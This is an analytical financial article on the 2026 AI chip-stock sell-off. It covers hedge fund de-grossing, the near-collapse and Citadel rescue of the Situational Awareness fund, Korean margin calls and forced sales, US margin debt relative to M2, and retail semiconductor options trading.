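Trading by Goldman's clients in June and July fits the loop fairly well. In early June, stock-picking funds' gross exposure was at a five-year high, so they had a lot to cut. Hedge funds sold hyperscalers first, then chip and memory companies in the second half of June, then hardware component makers in July. By July 22 their technology selling was the heaviest in Goldman's ten years of data, about equal to an episode in the summer of 2024. Lin called it partly "a risk management exercise". Momentum trades, which buy recent winners and short recent losers, had been more volatile over the previous three months than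 at any time in 45 years outside recessions.

Funds were closing shorts as well as selling shares they owned, which traders call de-grossing. Closing a short means buying the shares back, so de-grossing supports unpopular shares while pushing down popular ones. Goldman's basket of high-volatility momentum stocks had fallen 32% from its peak, while the S&P 500 was nearly flat. Hedge funds unwinding one large trade would explain that gap much better than investors fleeing the stock market.

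Lin called the selling "a healthy reset". Exposure was back in the middle of its three-year range, and buying had resumed over the previous three sessions. He suggested buying US makers of AI infrastructure equipment, preferably through options that would limit losses, but warned that funds still had plenty left to sell. Goldman's public comments on hedge funds tend to be tactful because it earns money from their trading and borrowing, but its data that day did not rule out a recovery.

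### What hedge funds did in the dot-com bubble

Hedge funds that invest heavily in overpriced shares may know that the shares are overpriced. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) tested this on the boom that ended in 2000. It used the quarterly filings, known as 13Fs, in which 53 hedge fund managers disclosed their US shareholdings from 1998 to 2000. It defined technology stocks as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest price-to-sales ratios, whose shares soared and then crashed.

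These hedge fund managers raised technology from 16% of their stock portfolios to 29% in the third quarter of 1999. In March 2000, when the Nasdaq peaked, technology made up 31% of their stock portfolios, compared with 21% of the market as a whole. According to textbook theory, clever investors should instead sell or short overpriced shares, which would bring prices down.

In the quarter when the funds' technology weight jumped by 13 percentage points, technology's weight in the market rose by only 3, from 14% to 17%, so rising prices alone cannot explain the jump. The Morgan Stanley chart that Cembalest uses has no such benchmark, so a reader can't tell how far the funds had moved ahead of a market in which chip companies were also becoming much larger.

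A 13F omits short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also estimated the funds' net exposure from their monthly returns. Their formula for technology's share of a fund's net investment in stocks is

$$w_T = m_T + \frac{g}{b}\,(1 - m_T)$$

where $m_T$ is technology's weight in the market, $b$ is the fund's overall exposure to the market and $g$ is its extra tilt toward technology. For the five largest managers, $b$ was 0.42 and $g$ was 0.17, which gave a technology share of 49%. With the same tilt and twice the market exposure, it would have been about 31%. The low value of $b$ suggests that these managers had hedged against the market in general while keeping their technology shares, and this made their share look enormous. The same thing could have happened in Morgan Stanley's data.

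The managers also seem to have been skilled at choosing and timing their technology investments. Their stake in a typical technology company was largest, at 0.54% of its shares, one quarter before its price peaked. By the end of the peak quarter it had fallen to 0.40%, and they kept selling. They often moved the money into technology companies whose shares were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar stocks by about 4.5% in the following quarter, while copying their other holdings brought no clear advantage. But the evidence for skill covers only twelve quarters, and luck could explain some of it.

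Managers who resisted the technology boom fared badly. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999, and one of its funds lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced Tiger's liquidation in March 2000, just as the fall he had expected began. Soros Fund Management instead raised its technology allocation from under 20% to about 60% in a single quarter. It survived, but lost money and clients when prices fell.

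Hedge fund managers may have high exposure to these stocks even if they think prices are absurdly high, because they expect to sell before everyone else. High exposure is therefore a less useful sign of whether the stocks are fairly valued, and it is not much better for timing the market. Hedge funds' technology exposure relative to the market peaked in September 1999, and technology stocks then nearly doubled by February 2000. An investor who sold when the funds began reducing their exposure would have missed that gain.

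Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found that hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional buyers of technology stocks between 1997 and March 2000, though mutual funds and investment advisers invested more money. When the market began to fall, institutions sold broadly and individuals bought faster than before. A drop in hedge funds' exposure is therefore not necessarily reassuring, because the shares may have passed to people with less information and less ability to absorb a loss.

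Hedge funds were much smaller in the period Brunnermeier and Nagel studied than in 2026. The funds in their study owned about 0.3% of the US stock market, and even the biggest hedge funds of the time rarely had more than $20 billion, so they could sell without moving prices much. By 2026 Citadel alone managed $71 billion, and a two-year-old fund investing in a single theme had passed $20 billion.

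### The near-collapse of Situational Awareness

That fund was Situational Awareness, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, named after his 2024 essay predicting rapid progress in AI. It managed $1.5 billion in October 2025, when Fortune profiled him (Goldman, 2025). It gained 439% after fees in the first half of 2026, according to an investor letter cited in SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026), then lost 67% in July.

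Outsiders had little chance of seeing how exposed Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund was to chip stocks. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) counted $13.68 billion of positions in the fund's filing for the end of March. But $8.46 billion of that was in put options on nearly every major AI chip company. Puts gain value when the shares fall, and the filing counts them at the full value of the shares they cover, though the fund may have paid only a small fraction of that. By July, falling memory-chip shares were among the causes of Aschenbrenner's losses, even though a reader of the filing could have concluded that he was betting against chips.

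*Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, lists the memory makers SK Hynix and Sandisk among the fund's holdings, along with Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and Nebius, which rents out AI computing power. The fund had borrowed from banks to enlarge these bets. As the shares fell, the lenders made margin calls, and the fund had to sell holdings or raise new money.

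Borrowing makes this spiral much faster than VaR limits alone would. Suppose a fund buys $300 of shares with $100 of its own capital and $200 of borrowed money, and its lenders limit its holdings to three times its capital. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $270. The fund still owes $200, so its capital is down to $70, which supports only $210 of shares. It must sell $60 worth, more than a fifth of its remaining holdings, into a falling market. After another 10% drop, it has $49 of capital and must sell $42 more.

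It is uncertain how much Situational Awareness had borrowed. The Fortune article *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed the Journal's report that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. That ratio can't have applied to the whole fund, because a fall of 20% to 25% would then have wiped out all its capital. Some of its main holdings fell about 30%, yet a third of the fund's value survived. The ratio may have applied only to the shares it held on credit, or it may have included short positions.

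Accounts of the fund's size differ too. Roytburg put its peak capital at $45 billion, and the Journal put its assets at well over $20 billion. Roytburg also relayed that about $10 billion remained after the rescue. If that was what remained after a 67% loss, the fund had around $30 billion at the start of July, assuming clients added or withdrew little money.

The crisis peaked on Wednesday, July 29. Aschenbrenner tried to sell private holdings, including $3.5 billion of the fund's stake in Anthropic, to two investment firms, but the deal fell through. Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm, had heard that someone was in trouble and made contact that morning, five people told Reuters. Griffin and his deputies worked through the night on the fund's positions. Before trading opened on Thursday, Citadel had agreed to buy most of them.

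Reuters put the public share portfolio at $16 billion. The Journal reported that Citadel paid more than 10% below market value, which would be a discount of more than $1.6 billion on a portfolio of that size. CNBC reported that the fund had sold all its public positions, long and short, while the Journal said that Citadel took only the part bought with borrowed money. The Financial Times, as relayed by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, also said that the fund kept some public holdings. It added that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, two of the fund's main brokers, coordinated the sale, which would mean that another part of Cembalest's bank was involved in the kind of unwinding his page warned about. Citadel and Situational Awareness declined to comment to Reuters, and most of these details come from unnamed sources.

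Aschenbrenner's letters to investors are more reliable evidence. He wrote "We let you down" and compared the episode to a bank run. He said the fund had repaid its borrowing and closed its short positions, and was still up 80% for the year. The figures are consistent, since a gain of 439% followed by a loss of 67% leaves a gain of 78%. Only clients who had been in the fund since January earned that return, while someone who joined at the end of June lost two-thirds of their money in a month.

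Sources disagree about whether other traders deliberately drove the fund under. The Journal reported that rivals had worked out what it owned and shorted those shares, expecting it to have to sell. S3, a firm that tracks short selling, disputed this, according to the headline of PULSE's *Situational Awareness Not Target of Predatory Shorts, S3 Says* (2026). Lenders' demands and a 30% fall in the fund's main holdings were enough to cause its trouble without a conspiracy.

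The effect on the wider market is also hard to isolate. The SOX jumped 8.2% on the day of the sale, its biggest daily gain in over 15 months. UBS's *Constructive fundamentals support further US equity upside* attributed the gain partly to the Citadel deal, and argued that dumping the holdings on the open market could have caused a disorderly sell-off. But it also cited strong cloud results from Microsoft and Amazon and the hyperscalers' plans to spend even more on AI. The fund cannot have started the decline, since the SOX was already well below its record a week earlier. It probably deepened the losses in the last days of July, and the rebound suggests that investors had feared more forced sales.

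A selling spiral needs an outside buyer to stop it, and Citadel was that buyer. It had also taken over positions from the failing hedge funds Amaranth in 2006 and Sowood in 2007. One investor told Reuters that only a few firms could take on so much risk. The market's escape in July is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it depended on one of those firms having cash and wanting the shares at a discount.

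Losses also spread to the fund's backers. Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in it, lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in roughly a decade, according to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Part of the loss came from that stake and part from bad bets in Asian stock markets. Jane Street could afford the loss, having earned more than $40 billion in net trading revenue so far that year, and it never faced a margin call. Even so, Turner Batty, one of its partners, wrote in an internal note that the firm had closed much of the risk in the areas where it lost money and cut back in other strategies.

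In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed large banks about the fund's trading, according to people who spoke to Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*. Such an inquiry does not imply wrongdoing, and the fund said it would cooperate with any request. It stayed in business and kept its Anthropic shares. Hedgeweek reported that it would keep buying public shares, but without bank loans, in *Aschenbrenner commits to rebuilding after Situational Awareness suffers sharp July drawdown*. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, so it had recovered very little by the end of September.

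## Borrowing to buy shares, in South Korea and the United States

Situational Awareness borrowed from investment banks. Individuals in South Korea borrowed from their brokers to make a similar bet on some of the same shares, and faced the same kind of margin call in July.

Korea matters to the AI boom because it makes memory chips. AI processors need memory that can feed them data quickly, and Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and the American company Micron make nearly all of the fastest kind. By June 2, Samsung's shares had risen 195% in 2026 and SK Hynix's 265%, according to Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Falls After Hitting 8,900* (2026). The two companies make up more than half of the KOSPI, Korea's main share index, as Lee and Cha (2026) noted in *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee*.

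### From deposit to forced sale

Suppose an investor buys 10 million won of shares (about $6,600 in June 2026) with 4 million won of savings and a margin loan of 6 million won. The broker keeps the shares as security and watches the collateral ratio:

$$\text{collateral ratio} = \frac{\text{value of the collateral}}{\text{loan}}$$

The ratio starts at 167%. Korean rules require it to be at least 140% when the broker makes the loan, and the broker must then maintain a minimum that it sets itself, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kyobo Securities, Grace Period for Forced Sales Related to Market Stabilization Measures*. Most brokers set that minimum at around 140% too, according to 윤 (2026), *증시 폭락 '반대매매' 완화, 신용융자 담보비율 의무 3개월 면제*.

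Since 140% of 6 million won is 8.4 million won, this borrower reaches the limit when the shares have fallen 16%. By then the borrower has lost 40% of the original savings. The borrower would have reached the limit after a 30% fall if the loan had paid for half the shares, and after a 2% fall if it had paid for 70%.

Below the limit, the broker makes a margin call. The borrower can add cash or other collateral, or repay part of the loan. Otherwise the broker sells shares and uses the proceeds to reduce the loan. A sale is an inefficient way to restore the ratio, because it shrinks the collateral as well as the loan. At a 140% minimum, the broker has to sell shares worth 2.5 times the missing collateral:

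| Fall in the shares | Value of the shares | Collateral ratio | Borrower's own money left | Cash that would restore 140% | Shares the broker must sell instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 million won | 167% | 4.0 million | none | none |
| 16% | 8.4 million | 140% | 2.4 million | none | none |
| 20% | 8.0 million | 133% | 2.0 million | 0.4 million | 1.0 million |
| 30% | 7.0 million | 117% | 1.0 million | 1.4 million | 3.5 million |
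| 40% | 6.0 million | 100% | 0 | 2.4 million | 6.0 million |

Forced sales grow much faster than the fall in share price that causes them. The broker must sell an eighth of the holding after a 20% fall, but half of it after a 30% fall.

The borrower usually has a day or two to respond, so forced sales tend to come after a crash. When the KOSPI fell 7.24% on March 3, 2026, and 12.06% on March 4, the worry was about forced sales on March 5, as in Bloomingbit's headline *Will fears of forced liquidation hit on the 5th?* The delay gives borrowers time to find cash, but it also lets other investors sell before the brokers do.

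Small errors can be expensive for borrowers. Kakao Pay Securities told a customer that a ratio of 120% would be enough to avoid a forced sale, when its limit was 140%, and then sold the customer's shares (윤, 2026, *반대매매 사고 잇따르는데…증권사 '빚투' 빗장 활짝*). Waiting for a recovery also costs money, since the main brokers charge 4% to 6% annual interest on loans of up to a week and mostly over 9% on loans of 61 to 90 days (윤, 2026, *반대매매 담보의무 면제 3개월의 역설⋯'빚투' 이자 부담 눈덩이*).

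Korean investors can also buy shares on much shorter credit through unsettled purchases, in which they put down a deposit and owe the rest within two trading days. If they don't pay, the broker sells the shares on the third day, according to SBS Star's *300 Billion Won in Retail Stocks Liquidated Amid KOSPI Plunge*. A deposit of 2 million won buys 10 million won of shares when the required deposit is 20%, but only 5 million won when it is 40%. Mirae Asset Securities raised its 20% and 30% requirements to 40% from July 1 (Edaily, 2026).

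Journalists often confuse margin loans with credit for unsettled purchases. The Korea Times' *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level* (2026) reported 166.2 billion won of forced sales against margin loans on June 5, but SBS Star attributed almost the same figure for that day to unsettled purchases. Nearly all the daily forced-sale figures that made headlines in June and July cover unsettled purchases, so they leave out most of what happened to the loans in Cembalest's chart.

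### Borrowing grew more slowly than share prices

The Korea Financial Investment Association, the industry body that compiled the data for that chart, publishes total margin loans for each trading day. In October 2025, the total was already 49% above its level at the end of 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Semiconductor rally turns into debt-fueled leverage boom*. Press reports put it at 36.47 trillion won in mid-May 2026. It first passed 38 trillion won on May 29, according to The Financial News' *I Can't Focus on Work* (2026). *‘빚투 불개미’, 신용잔고 38.6조 역대 최고* (임, 2026) reported a record of 38.6 trillion won.

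By December 3 the balance had fallen by more than a third from that level, to 24.57 trillion won, as 윤 (2026) reported in *투자자예탁금 90조 회복…‘빚투’ 감소·인버스 쏠림에 증가세 지속 미지수*. Autumn figures in *신용융자 잔고, 하루만에 1조5211억 '뚝'* (최, 2026) show that borrowing rose again after July and then fell back.

| Date | Margin loans, in trillions of won | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 23.83 | The Korea Times |
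| End of 2025 | 27.29 | Bloomingbit |
| March 3, 2026 | 32.80 | Bloomingbit |
| June 1 | 37.68 | The Financial News |
| Record, around midyear | 38.6 | 임 |
| August 3 | 27.44 | 윤 |
| August 24 | 32.63 | 윤 |
| October 12 | 34.29 | 최 |
| November 10 | 26.55 | 최 |
| December 3 | 24.57 | 윤 |

Share prices rose faster than these loans, though a chart of the loans in won looks alarming. Margin loans grew 41% from the end of 2025 to their record, while the KOSPI rose nearly 120%, from about 4,200 to about 9,200, over roughly the same period. Loans also grew more slowly over a longer period, rising by about 140% in the 17 months from the end of 2024, while Axios put the index's gain over the year to late May at 207%.

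Margin loans were only about 0.5% of the market value of Korean shares in mid-July, according to 杨 in *韩国股市暴跌！每30名韩国成年人就有1人被追保，强平率从2.1%飙至10%*. If new share issues made little difference, that ratio had fallen by about a third during the rally. By this measure, the market depended less on borrowed money in June than in December 2025. The loan chart adds little to what the price chart already showed.

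However, the ratio offers limited reassurance for two reasons. It leaves out loans that investors take against shares they already own, which came to 25.49 trillion won on November 10. That was almost as much as the margin loans, so the chart covers only about half of what investors owed their brokers. The ratio also averages over all shareholders, most of whom have no loan. Someone who bought in June with 60% borrowed money would have faced a margin call if their shares fell 16%, however little other shareholders owed.

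Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for 9.1 trillion won of loans in mid-June, a little over a third of all margin loans on the KOSPI. These figures come from 杨's article, but they contradict its other reason for considering the average misleading, that borrowers had put nearly all the money into the two companies. The two made up more than half of the index by value, so borrowers held less of them, relative to their size, than investors as a whole. *‘빚투’ 삼전닉스에 쏠려… 신용융자 잔고 7조 달해* (김, 2026) reported nearly 7 trillion won of loans for the two companies in mid-November, which was still about a third of KOSPI loans.

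### The margin calls of July

The KOSPI's first big fall came on June 23, the day after the SOX peaked, when it lost almost 10%. It lost nearly 9% on July 13 and another 6.4% on July 16. SK Hynix fell 15.4% on July 13, its largest one-day drop on record. The KOSPI closed July at 6,595, and Lee and Cha reported that Samsung lost 21% and SK Hynix 35% over the month.

An investor who bought 10 million won of SK Hynix shares at the end of June with a 6 million won loan would have held shares worth 6.5 million won after a 35% fall. Subtracting the loan would have left only 500,000 won of the investor's original 4 million. In practice, the broker would have intervened well before that. The fall on July 13 alone would have reduced the collateral ratio to 141% for a purchase made at the previous close.

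The most widely repeated account of the damage came from a Goldman Sachs trader. The trader told clients in a July 16 note that 1.2 million people had received margin calls and that brokers had forcibly closed out about 350,000 accounts that week, according to 第一财经's *费城半导体指数跌入熊市，日本股王一个月腰斩* (2026). The 1.2 million figure is more than 3% of Korea's adult population.

Other sources give different numbers of closures. UBS's *Understanding semis volatility* put them at over 300,000. Caproasia's *South Korea Financial Supervisory Service (FSC) Reports Margin Calls* (2026) put them at 340,000 and attributed the figure to Korea's financial regulator. 赵, in *韩国股市杠杆绞杀实录*, gave a range of 320,000 to 460,000. A range that wide suggests an estimate rather than a count.

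The dates also conflict. UBS attributed the calls and closures to the 9% fall on July 13, and the Goldman trader dated the closures to that week, but 杨 gave nearly the same numbers as a running total up to July 13. Borrowers normally have at least a day to respond to a call, so brokers could hardly have closed hundreds of thousands of accounts on July 13 because of that afternoon's prices.

The Korea Financial Investment Association's data measure money, not accounts, so they cannot settle the matter directly, but they do show one error. 赵 reported forced sales of 344.2 billion won on July 13 alone, the most of any day in 2026. *4258억은 예고편?* (김, 2026) gives forced sales on unsettled purchases as 425.8 billion won for July 1 to 10 and 451.9 billion for July 1 to 13. July 11 and 12 were a weekend, so that leaves only 26.1 billion for July 13. The 344.2 billion is almost certainly the total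 for July 1 to 9, which is how 杨 used it. The highest reported daily figure in that period was 142.2 billion won, on July 9, which The Financial News (2026) also gives.

The value of forced sales also makes 350,000 closures in one week look doubtful. Forced sales at the major brokers averaged 43.9 billion won a day in July, or about 970 billion won over 22 trading days, according to 이데일리's *난 전문투자자” 잘 나가더니…439억 반대매매 '피눈물'* (2026). Divided among 350,000 accounts, the whole month's total is 2.8 million won each, or roughly $1,800, and four days' worth is about $330. Smaller brokers would add something, and sales that week were probably above the month's average. Even so, either most of these accounts were tiny or the count is too high. The claim of 1.2 million margin calls is easier to believe, because a call need not lead to a sale.

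July was still a hard month for borrowers. Margin loans fell by more than 11 trillion won, about 30%, between their record high and the end of the month. On July 31 alone they fell by 3.2 trillion won, the largest one-day drop on record. 최 warned against reading such drops as forced sales, because the balance also reflects new loans and voluntary repayments. Forced sales came to only 970 billion won, which suggests that borrowers repaid most of the money themselves, from savings or by selling shares before their brokers did.

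Forced sales were also small compared with ordinary trading. In the March crash they averaged 83.9 billion won a day, or 0.13% of the value of all trades, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increased Market Volatility Prompts FSS to Call for Stronger Controls*. On July 13, Korean individuals bought a net 4.5 trillion won of shares, over 30 times the forced sales of July 9. Foreign investors and Korean institutions were the net sellers, and the institutions sold partly because of leveraged funds tied to Samsung and SK Hynix. So brokers' forced sales cannot have been the main cause of that day's fall.

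### What research finds about forced selling

Counting only the sales that brokers carry out may miss much of the effect. The best evidence comes from China, where individuals had borrowed heavily before the Shanghai market lost about a third of its value in under four weeks in June and July 2015. *Leverage-Induced Fire Sales and Stock Market Crashes* (Bian, He, Shue and Zhou, 2018) uses trading records for individual margin accounts, which show how close each borrower was to the limit on every day of the crash.

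Borrowers sold more as their accounts approached the limit, even before they reached it. People with large loans might own worse shares, which could also explain the selling, so the researchers compared investors who held the same share on the same day. Those closer to their limit sold more of it. Bad news about the company cannot explain this difference, because everyone who held the share faced the same news.

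They also found that shares held mostly by borrowers near their limits fell further than other shares and later made up the difference. That recovery points to forced selling rather than a change of opinion, because prices would have stayed down if the sellers had known something bad about the companies.

The worst selling came from accounts that official figures did not cover. Besides taking regulated loans from brokers, Chinese investors borrowed through online platforms that allowed much larger loans relative to their savings. These accounts held fewer shares in total than the regulated ones but contributed more to the crash. An observer could have learned little about that risk from a low ratio of official margin loans to market value. The Korean loan chart also omits unsettled purchases, leveraged funds and loans against existing holdings, though these are all legal and regulated.

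Borrowing to buy shares makes a market more fragile only in some conditions. *Trader Leverage and Liquidity* (Kahraman and Tookes, 2017) found that margin trading in India normally made shares easier to trade, because borrowers tended to buy when prices dipped, but had the opposite effect in severe downturns. The paper compared shares just above and below the cutoff in a rule that uses trading costs to decide which shares investors may buy on margin. Korean individuals' purchases on July 13 fit the normal pattern of buying on dips, while the loan repayments of late July fit the harmful effect found in severe downturns.

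The Chinese results suggest that selling by borrowers probably pushed Korean chip shares down in July by more than the official forced-sale figures imply. They give less support to the idea that this selling explains the whole decline. Prices that fall only because of forced selling should recover within weeks or months, at least compared with other shares. But the KOSPI closed at 5,242 on December 4, about a fifth below its level at the end of July.

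### The regulators and the borrowers who came back

Korean officials had seen the risk before July. On June 24, the day after the index's 10% fall, the Financial Supervisory Service called in the chief risk officers of the main brokers and asked the brokers to check how they managed their lending limits. *신용융자 36조 돌파‧미수 반대매매 5배 늘어…금감원 CRO 간담회* (김, 2026) reports that margin loans had passed 36 trillion won and that forced sales at major brokers were averaging over 37 billion won a day.

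Several brokers soon loosened their lending limits instead. KB Securities removed its cap of 2 billion won in margin purchases per customer on July 29, and NH Investment & Securities removed a cap of 500 million won on August 11. Kiwoom Securities let some customers borrow more against the same holdings. Brokers earn interest and commissions from borrowers, and the main firms' profits had more than doubled in the first half of the year. An official at the regulator said in late August that the industry should in principle manage margin lending itself, but that the regulator would act if necessary.

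Borrowers responded quickly, and margin loans rose by more than 5 trillion won in the three weeks after August 3. By October 12, the loans had regained over half of their earlier decline. The July falls had therefore reduced the debt only briefly, and many borrowers were exposed again when prices fell in the autumn. Forced sales on unsettled purchases reached nearly 176 billion won in three days in mid-October, according to *미수금 반대매매 사흘간 1758억원…주가 반등에도 부담↑* (양, 2026).

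In early November the KOSPI fell 11% in two days, and officials finally acted directly on margin loans. On November 6 they announced they would suspend brokers' duty to maintain collateral ratios from November 9 until January 31, 2027. They had used the same measure in 2022. It lets brokers delay forced sales or lower their minimum ratio but does not require them to. KB Securities cut its minimum from 140% to 130% for all customers, NH did so for customers who agreed, and Korea Investment & Securities offered a delay of one trading day.

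At 130%, the borrower with 10 million won of shares and a 6 million won loan has room for a 22% fall instead of 16%. That helps if prices recover soon, but if they keep falling, the broker sells later at a lower price and the borrower pays more interest. 노 (2026), in *증시 급락 때마다 꺼내든 반대매매 유예 카드···증권사 건전성 관리 시험대*, raised the same objection, that the waiver could lead to larger forced sales later. Brokers would also bear more of the risk, since the shares might no longer cover the loans.

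The waiver's effect on prices is hard to judge. Loans fell by 1.52 trillion won on November 10, the second-largest daily drop on record, but share sales take two trading days to settle, so the drop probably reflects selling on November 6. The KOSPI kept falling until November 25, when it closed at 4,698, and then rose for six straight sessions. Officials had relied on persuasion while loans were growing but relaxed a binding rule once prices were falling, so brokers and borrowers could reasonably expect the same help next time.

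By December, individuals had become much less willing to borrow to buy shares. 이데일리's *증시 급락에 식어가는 빚투 열기…신용잔고 1년來 최저* (2026) reported on November 30 that margin loans were at their lowest in 13 months. Investors' cash at brokers also fell, from 139.6 trillion won on June 4 to 88.6 trillion in late October, according to The Korea Times' *Investor deposits at brokerages plunge on stock market volatility* (2026). It was back above 90 trillion in early December, but the two exchange-traded funds that individuals bought most in the week to December 4 both gain when Korean shares fall. The KOSPI fell 5% on the last day of that week.

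Loans on December 3 were 36% below their record, but the KOSPI was 40% below its June high of about 9,200, so the ratio of loans to market value was much the same as at the peak.

### US margin debt and the money supply

Cembalest also warned that US margin debt was high relative to M2, a measure of the money supply. Margin debt reached a record $1.4 trillion in May 2026, up 54% in a year, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in A Wealth of Common Sense's *Leverage in the Stock Market* (2026). M2 was roughly $23 trillion, so the ratio was about 6%, up from a little over 4% a year earlier.

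The S&P 500 rose by roughly a quarter over the same year, so American investors' borrowing grew about twice as fast as share prices, a warning sign that is absent from the Korean figures.

Share prices can fall further before American borrowers face a forced sale than before Korean borrowers do. Under Federal Reserve rules, Americans can usually borrow no more than half the price of the shares they buy. Brokers must then ensure that the borrower's own money stays above 25% of the shares' value. Someone who borrows half the price reaches that minimum after the shares fall 33%, about twice the fall that brings the Korean borrower in the example to the limit. Many US brokers set higher minimums, which narrows the difference.

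The ratio has been a more reliable indicator than the total amount of debt, though not a precise one. The figures below are rough, and they combine the New York Stock Exchange's count up to 2013 with a slightly broader count after that from FINRA, which regulates brokers.

| Date | Margin debt | Ratio to M2 | What the S&P 500 did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | $279 billion | 5.9% | Fell 49% by October 2002 |
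| July 2007 | $381 billion | 5.2% | Peaked in October 2007, then fell 57% |
| April 2013 | $384 billion | 3.7% | More than doubled by February 2020 |
| May 2018 | $669 billion | 4.8% | Fell almost 20% late in the year and recovered by the next spring |
| October 2021 | $936 billion | 4.4% | Peaked in January 2022, then fell 25% |

Margin debt passed its 2007 record in April 2013, and an investor who sold for that reason missed one of the longest rises in the market's history. Dividing margin debt by M2 would have prevented that mistake, because the ratio was still well below its earlier peaks. But the ratio was higher in May 2018, before a short setback, than in October 2021, before a bear market. Only two earlier peaks in the table were above 5%, and both came before severe falls. This suggests that a ratio that high may be a warning sign, but two cases can't establish a threshold. The ratio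 in May 2026 was about the same as in March 2000.

There is also no strong reason to divide by M2 in particular. Investors secure margin loans with shares, not bank deposits. When share prices rise, they can borrow more against the same holdings while M2 hardly changes, so the ratio tends to be high whenever shares have risen a lot. The distance from the 200-day average has the same defect. M2 can also move for unrelated reasons. It grew by about a quarter in 2020, as the government sent money to households and the Federal Reserve bought bonds, and this held the ratio down in 2021.

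A Wealth of Common Sense pointed out that margin debt also excludes leveraged ETFs, the borrowing built into futures and options, and loans that investors construct by combining several options. Total borrowing is probably much higher. Some of the excluded borrowing has grown quickly, so even a correct comparison with March 2000 could understate how much investors owed in 2026.

The ratio is of limited use for timing because FINRA publishes each month's margin debt about three weeks after the month ends. Investors could not see May's record until the second half of June, just as chip shares were reaching their peak, and they could not tell until later that borrowing had grown too far to last.

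## Trading in semiconductor options

An option lets an investor bet on far more shares than the same money would buy outright, without borrowing. The buyer can lose the whole premium but no more, and never receives a margin call.

Suppose a chip stock trades at $100. A call with a strike price of $100 gives its buyer the right to buy the share at that price, and a put with the same strike gives the right to sell at it. At the volatility investors expected of large chip stocks in June 2026, a one-month option of either kind would cost about $8.30 a share. A US contract normally covers 100 shares, so one call costs $830, while the shares themselves would cost $10,000. If the stock ends the month at $120, the call is worth $20 a share and its buyer has made 141%, compared with 20% for a shareholder. If the stock ends at $100, the call buyer loses the full $830 even though the share price hasn't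 changed. A put buyer would make the same 141% if the stock fell to $80.

During the autumn fall, an investor bought 20,000 puts on the VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a fund of chip shares, according to EconoTimes' *Investor Spends $93 Million on Puts Betting Semiconductor ETF Will Fall* (2026). The strike price was $380, about 8% below the fund's price at the time, and the puts ran until September 2027. The premium works out at $46.50 a share, so if the buyer holds the puts until they expire, the trade makes money only if the fund is then below $333.50, about 19% below its price at the time of the purchase.

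### Whose trades the chart counts

Cembalest's chart shows that the average daily premium traded had reached about five times its 2020 average by May, but the chart's title doesn't mention retail customers. The data came from Citadel Securities, a trading firm founded by Ken Griffin. It is separate from the hedge fund business that bought Situational Awareness's portfolio.

The chart almost certainly covers retail customers only. It is dated May 28, the day Scott Rubner, a strategist at Citadel Securities, published the same multiple in a passage about retail traders. Rubner (2026), in *Global Roadshow Insights*, put the premium traded in chip options at about five times the historical monthly average. Becher and Weiss (2026), in *The Return of Momentum and Retail Influence*, put the amount at $1.6 billion a day and specified that this covered the firm's own retail platform.

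That platform handles roughly 35% of US retail trading. The chart therefore leaves out most retail trading and all institutional trading, and some of the growth it shows could have come from Citadel Securities winning orders from competitors. The baseline is also uncertain. Rubner compared May with the historical average, while Cembalest's chart compares it with 2020. The two comparisons would give the same multiple only if 2020 was a typical year.

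Premium traded measures turnover, so a customer who buys a call for $800 in the morning and sells it for $900 in the afternoon adds $1,700 to the total but ends the day with no position. This matters because customers hold these options briefly. According to Citadel Securities' *The Toolkit Expands* (2026), the average option on its platform had less than three days left to run.

### Testing the fivefold figure

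The premium for an option whose strike price equals the share price is roughly

$$\text{premium} \approx 0.4 \times S \times \sigma \times \sqrt{T}$$

where $S$ is the share price, $\sigma$ is the annual volatility that investors expect and $T$ is the time to expiry in years. The $8.30 in the example is 0.4 × $100 × 0.72 × √(1/12). If the share price triples and volatility rises by half, the premium per contract rises 4.5 times, so a chart of premium would show a boom even if customers traded no more contracts than before.

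According to Rubner, customers traded about 2.7 times the average number of option contracts on chip stocks in May 2026. Because total premium was up fivefold, premium per contract had risen by a factor of about 1.9. The increase in contracts therefore contributed somewhat more to the rise in total premium than higher prices per contract did.

Contract counts are also flawed, because companies split their shares. After Nvidia's ten-for-one split in June 2024, an investor needed ten new contracts to cover the same value of shares as one old contract. Retail trading in chip options set its previous record for contracts that same month. Shorter expiries also lower the premium per contract. On the $100 stock, an option with one trading day left costs about $1.80 instead of $8.30. Options that expire on the day of the trade made up nearly half of all retail option volume at Citadel Securities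 in 2026, up from 13% in 2021.

The underlying companies had also grown in value. *1H 2026 Market Structure & Flows* (Rubner, 2026) found that chip companies' share of the S&P 500 had quadrupled since June 2020, to nearly a fifth. The index itself more than doubled over that time, so the combined value of its chip companies rose at least eightfold, partly because companies joined the index. If the chart's baseline is 2020, option premium grew more slowly than the value of the shares.

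The comparison would be less reassuring with the historical average as the baseline, because chip companies were worth much more in most later years than in 2020. Comparing with the previous record for premium, set in March 2024, avoids this problem. Premium in May 2026 was about 25% above that record, while the SOX had roughly doubled, so individuals were trading less option premium relative to the size of the industry than at the 2024 peak.

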